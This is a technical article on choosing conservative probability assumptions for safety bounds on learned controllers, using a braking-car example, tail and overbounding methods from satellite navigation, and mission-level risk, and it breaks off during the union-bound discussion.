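# Choosing conservative probability assumptions when bounding the failure risk of learned controllers

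## What a probabilistic safety bound claims and what it assumes

A probabilistic safety bound is a mathematical guarantee that a controlled system, such as a car, a drone or a walking robot, has at most some small probability of entering an unsafe state over a stated period. Engineers use such bounds when they cannot rule out failure, and machine learning has made that situation common. If a neural network finds obstacles in camera images, for example, nobody can derive its errors from a short description of the network, so analysts treat the errors as random and calculate how often they lead to a crash. The calculation needs assumptions about how large the errors are, how often they occur and whether they occur together. If these assumptions are too favourable, the true risk can be many times higher than the bound, even if the mathematics is correct. Analysts therefore look for conservative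 assumptions, which err towards overstating the risk.

### The closed loop and the form of the bound

A learned controller is a control system in which engineers fitted at least one part to data: the policy that chooses actions, the model of how the system moves, or the perception component that interprets sensor readings. It forms a closed loop with the physical world, because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, describe the loop with four equations for each time step t:

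x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))
y(t) = g(x(t), w(t))
z(t) = h(y(t))
u(t) = c(z(t))

Here x is the state (for a car, its position and speed), y is the sensor reading, w is sensor noise, z is the output of the learned perception component and u is the control action. The functions f, g, h and c stand for the physics, the sensor, the network and the control rule.

The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as those in which the car has hit something. The horizon T is the number of steps the guarantee covers. The failure probability is the probability that the closed loop enters the unsafe set within T steps. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) points out that if random disturbances have no upper limit on their size, the state eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1 under any controller. Bounds of this type therefore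 need a finite horizon.

In full, the bound reads as follows. With confidence at least 1 − β over the data, the failure probability is at most ε, provided that a list of assumptions holds. In symbols, with S for the safe set:

P_data [ P( x(t) ∈ S for all t = 0, …, T ) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − β

Mestres and colleagues prove a bound of this form for controllers designed from recorded samples of the disturbance. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for barrier certificates, which are functions of the state whose behaviour along trajectories bounds the risk. Both results depend on substantial assumptions. Wu and colleagues require exact knowledge of the dynamics f and disturbances that stay within a closed and bounded set. Mestres and colleagues assume that the disturbance has the same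 distribution in every state and at every time, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Both require independent samples from the same distribution that the system will meet in operation.

### Failure probability against confidence level

The numbers ε and β refer to different repetitions. If one finished car made a great many drives, the bound claims that at most a fraction ε of them would end in a crash. If the engineers collected their data afresh many times and computed a new bound each time, at most a fraction β of those bounds would be false. When a bound is false, the failure probability could be as high as 1, so the average failure probability over the data sets the engineers might have collected is guaranteed only to be at most ε + β. With ε = 0.000001 and β = 0.01, that guarantee is about 1 percent, and quoting ε alone leaves out nearly all of it.

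β enters because the data are a random sample. When Mestres and colleagues suppose that the mean and variance of the relevant quantity are known exactly, their guarantee contains a single probability and no confidence level. When they replace that knowledge with samples, it contains both.

Confidence is the cheaper of the two to improve. For one of their methods, a sufficient number of samples is

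N ≥ (2/δ) · (ln(1/β) + d)

where δ limits the probability of violating the safety condition in one control step and d is the dimension of the problem. With d = 1, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01 the formula gives 113 samples. Cutting β to one in a million raises the number to 297. Cutting δ to 0.001 instead raises it to 11,211. There is little excuse, then, for a weak confidence level where a formula of this sort applies, while a very small failure probability demands either a great deal of data or further assumptions.

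A bound is also an upper limit, not an estimate, so the actual failure rate can be much lower. In a simulation of a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor, Mestres and colleagues set δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01 for each of 20 steps. Under the theory, up to 88 percent of runs could then leave the corridor, with 80 percent confidence in that limit for the sample-based methods. Far fewer runs did. They attribute the gap partly to their method's limited knowledge of the disturbance and partly to its treatment of each step separately.

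### Random variation, lack of knowledge and independence

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from random variation in a quantity itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of the quantity (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017, *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*). For example, uncertainty about whether a detector will miss the next video frame is aleatory, but uncertainty about the detector's true miss rate is epistemic, because that rate is a fixed number that we don't know exactly.

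Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, further divides lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. In the bound, ε describes random variation, and β covers the part of parameter uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample. The formula has no symbol for model uncertainty (such as whether missed frames really occur independently) or completeness uncertainty (such as whether anyone thought of low sun). Both fall under the bound's assumptions, and collecting more data of the same sort does not reduce them.

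Those lists repeatedly use three terms from probability theory. A marginal distribution describes one error on its own. For example, a detector's 10 percent miss rate at 40 metres is a marginal probability, which does not determine whether the misses are isolated or clustered. Two events are independent if one occurring does not change the probability of the other. If misses are independent, the detector misses two given consecutive frames with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the two frames are always missed together, the probability is 10 percent, even though the marginal distribution is the same. Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each draw comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another, like repeated rolls of one die. Successive frames from a single drive are not i.i.d., because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Some methods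 need only exchangeability, the weaker property that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution.

### A braking car

Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, study a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes on the output of a learned detector. The example is small enough to follow by hand and contains most of the difficulties of larger systems. In each time step of length τ, the distance d to the obstacle shrinks by τ times the speed v, and the speed falls by τ times the braking command b:

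d[t] = d[t − τ] − τ · v[t − τ]
v[t] = v[t − τ] − τ · b[t − τ]

The detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images. A filter passes a detection to the brakes if at least two of the last three frames contained one. The controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking by comparing two quantities with separate thresholds: the time left before a collision, d/v, and a quantity based on the remaining distance minus the braking distance. The braking distance, ignoring the system's response delay, is μ · v² / (2 · a_max), where a_max is the maximum deceleration and μ is a coefficient for road friction. The car is safe if it always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

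Probability assumptions enter this system at five points.

| Point of entry | A typical assumption | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error | The controller receives the exact distance, or a distance with an error of known distribution | Large errors are more frequent than the distribution allows |
| Missed frames | The chance of a miss depends only on the distance and the last few frames | Glare or fog hides the obstacle for longer than the model's memory |
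| Road friction | The coefficient μ equals 1 and the car slows exactly as commanded | The road is wet or icy |
| Test data | The test frames are i.i.d. draws from the conditions of use | Thousands of frames come from a handful of drives |
| Operating conditions | Weather, speeds and obstacles in service match those in testing | The car goes on sale in a snowier country |

Cleaveland and colleagues address the second point in some detail. In their 2021 model, the chance of detection can rise as the car gets closer and can depend on recent frames, because weather and similar camera positions tie consecutive results together. The other entries are simpler. The controller uses the true distance once the filter reports an obstacle, and μ is 1. For a car at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 25 metres if μ = 1 and 37.5 metres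 if μ = 1.5, so the choice of μ can determine whether the car stops in time after a late detection.

An analyst has to write a new list of assumptions for each system. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues list six for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline: the vehicle starts in a state that the verification covered, it moves as the model predicts, its error on the distance to obstacles stays within limits, its error on the position of the pipeline does too, the obstacle detector misses no obstacles, and it raises no false alarms. Some of these matter only part of the time. For example, the error on the distance to an obstacle has no effect until the detector has found one. They add that assumptions about a single component are almost always correlated. One blurred sonar image, for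 instance, can cause a missed or false alarm and probably also makes the distance reading meaningless. Fog could have a similar effect on the car's camera.

### What makes an assumption conservative

Let 𝒜 be the set of cases that the analyst considers possible, where each case a specifies all the error distributions and the dependence between them. Let p(a) be the failure bound that the calculation gives under case a. An assumption a* is conservative if

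p(a*) ≥ p(a) for every a in 𝒜.

The definition constrains the output of the calculation, regardless of how pessimistic the input looks. It is also relative to 𝒜, so a friction value can be conservative for all wet roads but optimistic for ice. The NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms includes a similar concept, bounding analysis, whose assessed outcome must meet or exceed the severity of all credible outcomes in both magnitude and frequency. The word "credible" plays the same role as 𝒜 by limiting what the analysis must cover.

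Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) call a model conservative if the lowest probability of safety it yields is no higher than the true one. A conservative assumption achieves this only if the real system is among the cases in 𝒜. Cleaveland and colleagues criticise earlier models of learned perception on this ground. Some of those models ignored the uncertainty from finite data and the mismatch between a coarse model and a continuous world. Their users assumed that the result was conservative, which can produce a false verdict of "safe".

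Intuition is a poor guide here, as a simplified version of the braking car shows. The car travels at 11 metres per second, brakes at 10 metres per second squared, makes one decision per second and fails only if it reaches the obstacle. It detects the obstacle at a distance of d metres with probability 1 − d/20. An analyst who knows only that the car starts 13 or 14 metres away would naturally take 13 as the cautious value.

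- From 14 metres, the car detects the obstacle in time with probability 0.30. It is then 3 metres away at 1 metre per second and has two more chances to detect it, at 3 metres and at 2 metres. It stops safely with probability 0.30 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.2955.
- From 13 metres, the first detection has probability 0.35. The car is then 2 metres away at 1 metre per second with one more chance, and it stops safely with probability 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315.

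The shorter distance is safer because the gain in detection outweighs the lost metre. With a less steep detection curve, 1 − d/40, the order reverses, so the same assumption is conservative for one detector and optimistic for another. A higher speed can also be safer. In a second example from Cleaveland and colleagues, a car 20 metres away is safer at 9 metres per second (0.5) than at 8 (about 0.34), because the faster car is quicker to reach the zone where the controller brakes hard.

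The effect also occurs in their fuller model, but less often. They simplified the model by always keeping the transition to the closer or faster state, which they assumed was the worse one. In a case small enough to check exhaustively, this gave a safety probability of 0.990 when the true minimum was 0.986, understating the risk of failure by more than a quarter. The assumption held in 15 of the 17 pairs of states that they compared, and the simplified model did not overstate safety in their larger experiments. The simplification is therefore useful for speeding up a calculation, but its result cannot be relied on as a bound.

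Adding noise can lower the computed risk, so it is another habit that looks safer than it is. Satellite operators compute the probability that two objects will collide from an estimated miss distance and the uncertainty in that estimate. Balch and colleagues explain that, past a certain point, more uncertainty lowers this probability because a wider distribution puts more of its mass on positions where the objects would miss each other. For an estimated miss distance of five times the objects' combined radius, their formula gives a peak probability of about 1.5 percent when the standard deviation of the error is 3.5 times that radius, and about 0.02 percent when it is 50 times. An analyst who inflated the error from the first value to the second as a precaution would cut the computed risk by a factor of more than 70.

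### Why worst-case bounds are often no help

A worst-case bound avoids these questions by leaving out probability and requiring the system to stay safe under every disturbance in a fixed set, however rare. Chen (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Stochastic Systems*, explains that worst-case analysis needs a limit on the disturbances, whereas stochastic analysis can replace that limit with statistics. Worst-case analysis is useful for road friction because, if μ never exceeds 1.5, the analyst can compute the longest braking distance without knowing how often it rains.

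Worst-case analysis is useless for missed frames, because a detector that can miss any single frame can miss all of them, and then the car never brakes. The same difficulty arises with any error that follows a bell curve, since no finite value is impossible. Chen's simplest example is a point that moves by pure random noise. It could reach any position in the space, so no safe region contains all the positions it could reach. Wu and colleagues note that even when disturbances are bounded, requiring safety against every one of them can be overly conservative or leave no solution. Engineers can cut the distribution off at, say, three standard deviations and guard against everything inside, but they then need the probability of an error outside the cut, which still requires an assumption about the distribution.

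### True theorems with false premises

A probabilistic safety theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, the failure probability is at most ε". If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't limit the failure probability of the actual system. Theorems without probabilities have the same structure. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) proves that a system with a corrected perception component never leaves a chosen safe set if the perception component conforms to a contract, which is a stated condition on its outputs. The proof doesn't establish whether a given network conforms to the contract in fog.

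A false assumption does not by itself cause an accident. Ruchkin and colleagues stress this about their underwater vehicle, which may still complete its mission in murky water or a strong current, even though the verification accounted for neither. In those conditions, it may also hit an obstacle that the verified model always avoids.

Where conditions vary from one drive to the next, the cost of a false premise is easy to express:

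failure probability ≤ ε + probability that the assumptions fail

Suppose ε is one in a million, but the bound holds only in clear weather. Fog occurs on one drive in a thousand, and in fog the car crashes one time in ten. Crashes in fog therefore occur on one drive in ten thousand, which is a hundred times ε. Reducing ε further would barely change the total risk, so it makes more sense to work on reducing the risk from fog.

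Ruchkin and colleagues propose estimating the second term while the vehicle operates, using monitors that compute how confident one can be that each assumption still holds. If the list of assumptions is complete, that confidence gives a lower limit on the probability that the mission is on track. They acknowledge that this monitoring is difficult because the assumptions concern true distances, which the vehicle can measure only through its own sensors and perception.

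## Choosing the shape of the error distribution

The distance a learned detector reports is rarely exact, so a conservative controller keeps a safety margin. The size of the margin it needs depends on how often large errors occur. Analysts can usually estimate the typical size of the errors from a modest amount of data, but they have few or no measurements of very large errors, so they have to assume a shape for that part of the distribution.

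### From a chance constraint to a safety margin

Suppose the braking car must stay at least 5 metres from the obstacle, and its detector reports the true distance plus an error e with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Positive errors are dangerous because they make the obstacle seem farther away than it is. A chance constraint limits the probability of an unwanted event to a small number δ. Here the event is that the car accepts a distance as safe when the true distance is less than 5 metres.

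The car can meet this constraint by accepting only reported distances of at least 5 + kσ. If the true distance is below 5 metres, a report that high requires an error greater than kσ. It is therefore enough to choose k so that

P( e > kσ ) ≤ δ

The safety margin is kσ, where k is the multiplier. If the errors might have a nonzero mean, the margin must also cover the largest plausible mean.

### Five assumptions and their multipliers

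The most common assumption is a Gaussian distribution, which gives k = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020) explain in *Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* that this assumption is popular partly because a linear function of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, which makes the distribution of future positions easy to compute. Nonlinear dynamics almost always make the distribution non-Gaussian. For example, a car's forward progress is proportional to the cosine of its heading error. Even if the heading error is Gaussian, the progress has a maximum, and its distribution has a tail on only one side.

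Sub-Gaussian noise is a broader class that includes the Gaussian. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if the mean of exp(λe) is at most exp(λ²s²/2) for every number λ. Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its mean divided by that level. Applied to exp(λe), it gives

P( e > t ) ≤ exp( λ²s²/2 − λt )

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = t/s², where it equals exp(−t²/(2s²)). Setting this equal to δ gives a margin of s · √(2 ln(1/δ)). Error bounds for Gaussian processes, a common type of learned model, also often assume sub-Gaussian noise.

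The parameter s is never smaller than the standard deviation σ and can be much larger. For example, an error that is +1 metre once in 1,000 measurements, −1 metre once in 1,000, and otherwise zero has a standard deviation of 0.045 metres, but its smallest valid s is about 0.27 metres. An analyst who used σ in place of s would compute a margin of 0.24 metres for a risk of one in a million, but the error would exceed that margin once in 1,000 measurements.

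With only the mean and variance known, Cantelli's inequality applies. If e exceeds kσ, then (e + c)² exceeds (kσ + c)² for any c ≥ 0, so Markov's inequality gives

P( e > kσ ) ≤ (σ² + c²) / (kσ + c)²

The best choice is c = σ/k, which reduces the bound to 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to δ gives k = √(1/δ − 1). The bound cannot be tightened without further information, because an error that equals kσ with probability 1/(1 + k²) and −σ/k otherwise attains it. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution in the ambiguity set, which contains all distributions with the given mean and variance.

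Real errors often cluster around one value and become steadily rarer away from it. For such single-peaked distributions, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality improves Cantelli's bound to

P( e > kσ ) ≤ 4 / ( 9(1 + k²) ) for k² ≥ 5/3

The multiplier k comes from the worst single-peaked error distribution, which is a spike with a long flat strip on one side. Because the variance is fixed, putting more probability in the strip makes it shorter, so a smaller fraction of it extends past the margin kσ. The probability beyond the margin is largest when the strip holds a probability of 4/(3(1 + k²)) and one third of that lies beyond kσ. Setting the resulting tail probability, 4/(9(1 + k²)), equal to the allowed probability δ gives k = √(4/(9δ) − 1).

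Finally, the error may have bounded support, meaning it never exceeds some value B. A margin of B then reduces the risk to zero, so k = B/σ whatever the value of δ. The bound needs a physical or logical justification, such as a plausibility check that rejects any report more than 1 metre from a second measurement whose own error is bounded, and the largest error in a test set does not provide one.

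The table lists k for three risks, and the margin in metres when σ = 0.2 metres. The sub-Gaussian row uses s = σ, and the bounded row uses B = 1 metre.

| Assumption about the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.33 (0.47 m) | 3.09 (0.62 m) | 4.75 (0.95 m) |
| Sub-Gaussian | 3.03 (0.61 m) | 3.72 (0.74 m) | 5.26 (1.05 m) |
| Single-peaked, known variance | 6.59 (1.32 m) | 21.1 (4.21 m) | 667 (133 m) |
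| Known mean and variance only | 9.95 (1.99 m) | 31.6 (6.32 m) | 1,000 (200 m) |
| Bounded by 1 metre | 5 (1 m) | 5 (1 m) | 5 (1 m) |

Assuming that the error distribution has a single peak reduces Cantelli's margin by only about a third. The large reductions come from assuming that the tail falls exponentially or stops altogether. Lowering the allowed failure probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million adds 54 percent to the Gaussian margin and multiplies Cantelli's by 32. The distribution behind the 200-metre figure is far-fetched. It describes a detector that is accurate to a fraction of a millimetre except once in a million measurements, when it places the obstacle 200 metres too far away. Few engineers would design against that, but they need to justify ruling it out.

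At moderate risks, methods that use only the mean and variance can be practical. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) designs safety controllers using upper limits on the mean and covariance of the noise. The method works for any noise distribution within those limits, provided the noise is independent from step to step. In one case study, a worst-case analysis with bounded disturbances yielded no safe controller, while the probabilistic method produced one with a stated failure probability. To estimate the limits from data, Lavaei proposes repeating a run from the same starting point with the same control inputs, so that only noise makes the runs differ, and then inflating the estimates to allow for the finite sample.

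### A Gaussian margin with a heavier tail

The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom also looks like a bell curve, but for large errors its tail probability falls only as the inverse cube of the error. Suppose the car's distance errors follow this distribution, scaled to a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, but an analyst assumes they are Gaussian and sets the margin at 0.95 metres, or 4.75 standard deviations, for a risk of one in a million. The unscaled Student-t variable has variance 3, so the error exceeds the margin when that variable exceeds 4.75 × √3, or 8.23. The probability of this is 0.0019, about 1,900 times the intended risk.

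A routine check would probably miss the problem. For a risk of 1 in 20, the multiplier is 1.64 for the Gaussian and 1.36 for the Student-t, so the Gaussian model looks cautious at that level. At 1 in 100 the multipliers are still close, at 2.33 for the Gaussian and 2.62 for the Student-t. At one in a million, the Student-t multiplier is about 60, which gives a margin of almost 12 metres, compared with 0.95 metres for the Gaussian. If the errors follow the Student-t, there is an 83 percent chance that none of 100 test measurements will show an error above 0.95 metres.

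Data from the centre of a distribution are weak evidence about its tail. A fitted curve links the two only because the analyst chose a family of curves in which the centre determines the tail. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) compared the risks that models predicted with the frequencies observed in highD, a set of recorded motorway trajectories. Widely used models, including Gaussians and Gaussian mixtures, could be highly inaccurate for rare events. Bounds taken directly from the observed quantiles do not assume a Gaussian shape, but they still need data in the tail. The smallest risk that Cheng could predict accurately followed a close linear trend with the amount of data (r² about 0.995), and synthetic data gave a similar trend.

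### Extreme-value fits

Extreme-value theory models the tail separately. For many distributions, the amounts y by which errors exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P( e > u + y | e > u ) ≈ (1 + ξy/a)^(−1/ξ)

The scale a and shape ξ are fitted to only the largest errors, so the centre of the distribution no longer determines the tail. A Gaussian tail corresponds to ξ = 0 and a Student-t tail with 3 degrees of freedom to ξ = 1/3. A negative ξ means the error has a maximum.

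Extrapolation remains difficult even with the fit. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 measured errors exceed 0.5 metres, with a = 0.1 metres and an estimated ξ of 0.2. The formula gives a margin of 3.2 metres for a risk of one in a million. But with only 100 errors above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.12 even in favourable conditions. Varying ξ by two standard errors either way, with a held fixed, gives margins from 1.3 to 13 metres, and a cautious analyst would use the upper end.

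The extrapolation also assumes that the threshold is high enough for the approximation to work, that the large errors come from separate incidents, and that whatever produces errors of 0.5 metres also produces errors of 5 metres. The last assumption can easily fail for learned perception. Ordinary errors may come from blurred edges in the image, while very large ones come from a detector that has locked onto a different vehicle. If the data contain no mistakes of this second kind, the fitted tail doesn't account for them.

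### When a larger variance is less cautious

Engineers often respond to doubts about the tail by increasing σ. This works for a zero-mean Gaussian error and a fixed margin, since a wider Gaussian always puts more probability beyond the margin. It can fail when the shape of the distribution is uncertain. The error that is ±1 metre twice in 1,000 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.045 metres and exceeds a 0.95-metre margin once in 1,000 measurements. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, more than four times as large, exceeds that margin once in a million, so using it in place of the original error would understate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

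No single inflation factor for the Gaussian's standard deviation covers the Student-t error at every risk level. The factor must be about 12.5 at one in a million and about 100 at one in a billion, because the Gaussian tail eventually drops below the Student-t tail however much the Gaussian is widened.

Inflating the variance can raise the real risk if another part of the system uses that variance. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when two sensors disagree by more than 5σ. Doubling σ from 0.2 to 0.4 metres raises the alarm threshold from 1 metre to 2 metres, so faults of 1.5 metres pass without warning. In the satellite collisions that Balch and colleagues studied, a wider distribution can also lower the computed risk directly.

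### Overbounding

Engineers choose error distributions more systematically in satellite navigation. A receiver measures its distance to several satellites, and its position error is a weighted sum of the errors in those measurements. Aircraft need a guarantee about the sum, but the system can broadcast only a few numbers about each error. Engineers therefore replace each error distribution with an overbound, a simple distribution whose tails are at least as heavy. They use the overbounds to compute a protection level, a limit that the position error may exceed only with a tiny permitted probability.

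The condition uses the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the probability that the error is at most x. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system), trace the first successful version to DeCleene in 2000. If F_e describes the real error and F_o the overbound, the condition is

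F_o(x) ≥ F_e(x) where F_e(x) ≤ 1/2
F_o(x) ≤ F_e(x) where F_e(x) > 1/2

At every point on either side of the median, the overbound places at least as much probability farther out as the error distribution does. This is a stronger requirement than a larger variance because it compares the tails at every distance. The tightest Gaussian overbound has the smallest σ that meets this condition on both sides. DeCleene's version also requires the error and the overbound to be symmetric around zero and single-peaked, which measured errors seldom are.

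Paired overbounding, which Rife and colleagues introduced in 2006, drops those requirements. It uses one distribution on each side, so that

F_L(x) ≥ F_e(x) ≥ F_R(x) for every x

The left bound covers large negative errors, and the right bound covers large positive ones. The right bound needs a heavy right tail, but a wide Gaussian also has a heavy left tail, which would break the inequality for negative errors, so the engineer has to shift the whole curve to the right. For one slightly biased, heavy-tailed example, Li and colleagues obtained Gaussian bounds centred 10.55 metres from zero, although the bias of the errors was only 0.02 metres.

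Blanch and colleagues reduced the shift in 2018 with a two-step method:

1. Find a symmetric, single-peaked distribution for each side that bounds the data in the paired sense. It can have any such shape, so it needs less of a shift than a Gaussian.
2. Cover each of these distributions with a Gaussian that has the same centre, using DeCleene's condition, and keep the larger shift and the larger σ for both sides.

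The cumulative distribution function of a finite data set reaches 1 at the largest measured error, but a Gaussian's never does, so no Gaussian left bound can satisfy F_L ≥ F_e everywhere. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, called excess mass, which relaxes the condition to F_e(x) ≤ (1 + ε)F_L(x), with a corresponding change on the right. This multiplies the risk bound for a sum of n errors by (1 + ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0025 and ten errors, the factor is 1.025, a small correction that the engineer still needs to include.

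### Why overbounds survive addition

The purpose of all these conditions is to let engineers add errors safely. Let b be a second error that is independent of e. For a paired left bound,

F_(e+b)(x) = E[ F_e(x − b) ] ≤ E[ F_L(x − b) ] = F_(L+b)(x)

where E is the average over b. The inequality holds for each value of b, so it also holds for the average. Replacing b with its own bound in the same way, and then repeating the step for further errors, yields a bound on the whole sum.

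DeCleene's condition takes more care because the inequality changes direction in the middle. Let D(y) = F_o(y) − F_e(y), and let g be the density of b. When the distributions are symmetric, the value of D at −y is minus its value at y, so the two halves of the average combine into

F_(o+b)(x) − F_(e+b)(x) = ∫ D(y) · [ g(x − y) − g(x + y) ] dy, over y < 0

When x and y are both negative, x − y is nearer to zero than x + y, so the bracket is nonnegative if g is symmetric and falls away from a single peak. D(y) is also nonnegative there, so the overbound holds for the sum.

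A small example shows why the peak matters. Let e be +1 or −1 metre with equal probability, and let its overbound be +2 or −2. Let b also be +2 or −2. Then e + b can be 3, 1, −1 or −3, so it is at least 1 metre half of the time. The sum with the overbound can be 4, 0 or −4, so it is at least 1 metre only a quarter of the time. The overbound is conservative for e alone, but it understates this probability for the sum by a factor of two.

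Independence is just as essential. In the first proof, e has to keep the same distribution whatever the value of b. Four errors with standard deviation σ and pairwise correlation ρ have a sum whose standard deviation is

σ · √(4 + 12ρ)

If four errors each have standard deviation σ, their sum has a standard deviation of 2σ when they are independent and 4σ when they always move together. An engineer who assumes independent Gaussian errors and accepts a one-in-a-million risk sets the margin at 9.5σ. Under full dependence, the sum exceeds that margin nearly 9 times in 1,000. If the errors are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of only 0.3, the risk is about 280 times the intended one. The marginal distributions contain no information about dependence, so even perfect overbounds for all four errors would not prevent the engineer from underestimating the risk.

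A union bound avoids assuming that the errors are independent. If the sum of four errors exceeds the sum of their limits, at least one error must have exceeded its own limit. Allotting each of the four Gaussian errors a quarter of the permitted risk gives a total margin of 20.1σ, which is valid under any dependence. Liu and colleagues compare the two approaches for an average of n errors. For ten zero-mean errors and a risk of 1 in 1,000, their formulas give a limit of 0.98σ under independence and 3.72σ with the union bound. They consider the union bound too conservative and exclude interval-based methods that rely on it from their experiments. However, only the wider limit remains valid when the errors rise together.

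### Cauchy cores and Gaussian tails

Gaussian overbounds are loose when errors have heavy tails, since one σ must cover both the common small errors and the rare large ones. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) report this effect in *Jackknife ARAIM*, using worldwide simulations of aircraft navigation. With GPS alone, the 99.5th-percentile vertical protection level was 50 metres with Gaussian bounds and below 45 with a non-Gaussian method. Adding the European Galileo satellites should have improved the guarantee, but Galileo's errors have heavier tails, so the Gaussian protection level rose above 60 metres, while the non-Gaussian level was below 40.

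Near zero, Li and colleagues use a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak and very heavy tails, and farther out they use a Gaussian. Switching directly from one to the other would make the density jump upwards and break the single-peak condition in DeCleene's proof, so they insert a stretch of constant density between the two curves. For skewed or biased errors they use paired bounds. Two pure Cauchy curves would need a shift of 23.9 metres in their example, so they make each bound half Cauchy and half Gaussian near the centre, which cuts the shift to 0.04 metres. In the far tails they use separate paired Gaussian bounds.

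The symmetric test case draws 90 percent of errors from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre and the rest from one with a standard deviation of 10 metres. In a 24-hour satellite simulation with a permitted risk of one in a billion, the combined curve lowered the vertical protection level by 6.8 to 26 percent compared with a single Gaussian, with an average reduction of 15 percent.

In the published parameters, both the combined curve and the single Gaussian end in a tail with a standard deviation of 8.72 metres, but some of the errors come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Beyond about 37 metres, the true tail is therefore heavier than the fitted one. For a single measurement, the fitted tail gives a one-in-a-billion chance of an error above 52.3 metres, while the true chance is about 8 in a billion. The combined curve bounds the errors in the range where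 simulated errors were plentiful, but it underestimates the risk at the level that the application requires.

Li and colleagues collected one hour of measurements in urban Hong Kong and kept 4,562 errors from satellites low in the sky. Their paired bounds reduced the average vertical protection level by 48 percent compared with the two-step Gaussian method and by 21 percent compared with NavDEN, an older non-Gaussian overbound. The position error never exceeded 2.89 metres and stayed within all three protection levels at each of the 2,887 time points. But a few thousand errors can't test a risk of one in a billion. At that risk, the two-step bound gives a limit of 25.7 metres for a single positive error and the new bound gives 15.3 metres, and much of the difference comes from the shape assumed beyond the last measurement. Li and colleagues impose the paired inequalities only over the range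 of the measured errors. They also assume that the errors are independent, expecting any correlation to have a negligible effect on the protection level.

The benefit depends on how heavy the tails are. In a simulated mixture, varying the share of errors from the narrow component between 60 and 95 percent raised the saving over the two-step method from 6.5 to 24 percent. The new bound also needs more parameters than a single Gaussian, a drawback for systems that broadcast over narrow channels.

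### Overbounds from a neural network

A single overbound for all conditions has to cover the worst of them. Liu and colleagues instead train a neural network to output a Gaussian overbound for the current context, such as a satellite's elevation and signal strength. Their training objective fits the quantiles of the error, constrains the Gaussian to the cautious side of those quantiles, and penalizes the distance between the two. They train five networks from different random starting points and use the most conservative result in each tail, which they describe as a heuristic safeguard.

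For reflected signals in city streets, the new limits at a risk of 1 in 1,000 were on average 83 percent closer together than those of the two-step method. Most of that gain probably comes from the context, since the two-step method used only the pooled errors. A fairer comparison uses more than three million ionospheric errors from Hong Kong, for which aviation already has a bound that varies with conditions. The network's limits were about 71 percent closer together than that bound's. For symmetric tropospheric errors, a version of the method that used no context improved on the two-step bounds by only 6 percent.

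Liu and colleagues guarantee that the Gaussian is conservative only at the quantiles used in training and, under three further regularity assumptions, on a limited interval between them. By default they use 100 evenly spaced quantiles, so the outermost lies at roughly 1 in 100. Even the 1-in-1,000 limits in their experiments therefore depend on the Gaussian still covering the error beyond the outermost quantile.

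Small changes in training can also make the bound fail. In a synthetic test, lowering every quantile target by 0.2 percent kept the overbound conservative, but lowering it by only 0.05 percent left the most extreme 1 percent of errors uncovered. Giving all quantiles equal weight made the bound fail at probabilities below one in a million. Liu and colleagues could detect these failures because they knew the true distribution. For the real data, they subtracted the predicted mean from each error, divided by the predicted standard deviation, and checked the pooled results against a standard Gaussian. The method passed, but a pooled check can miss a rare context, such as a narrow street with a low satellite, in which the predicted bound is too small.

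## From the risk of one step to the risk of a mission

An error distribution and a safety margin determine the risk of a single control step. A mission can have thousands of steps, and its total risk also depends on how strongly failures in different steps are linked. Assuming independence is usually conservative if a single failure is enough to end the mission, but it can understate the risk by many orders of magnitude if many errors must coincide to cause a mission failure.

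### When a single failure is enough

Let p_t be the probability that the system is in an unsafe state at step t. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, adds these probabilities:

mission risk ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N

It holds under any form of dependence, because the sum counts every failed mission at least once. If failures in different steps are independent, the probabilities of staying safe multiply, and

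mission risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N)

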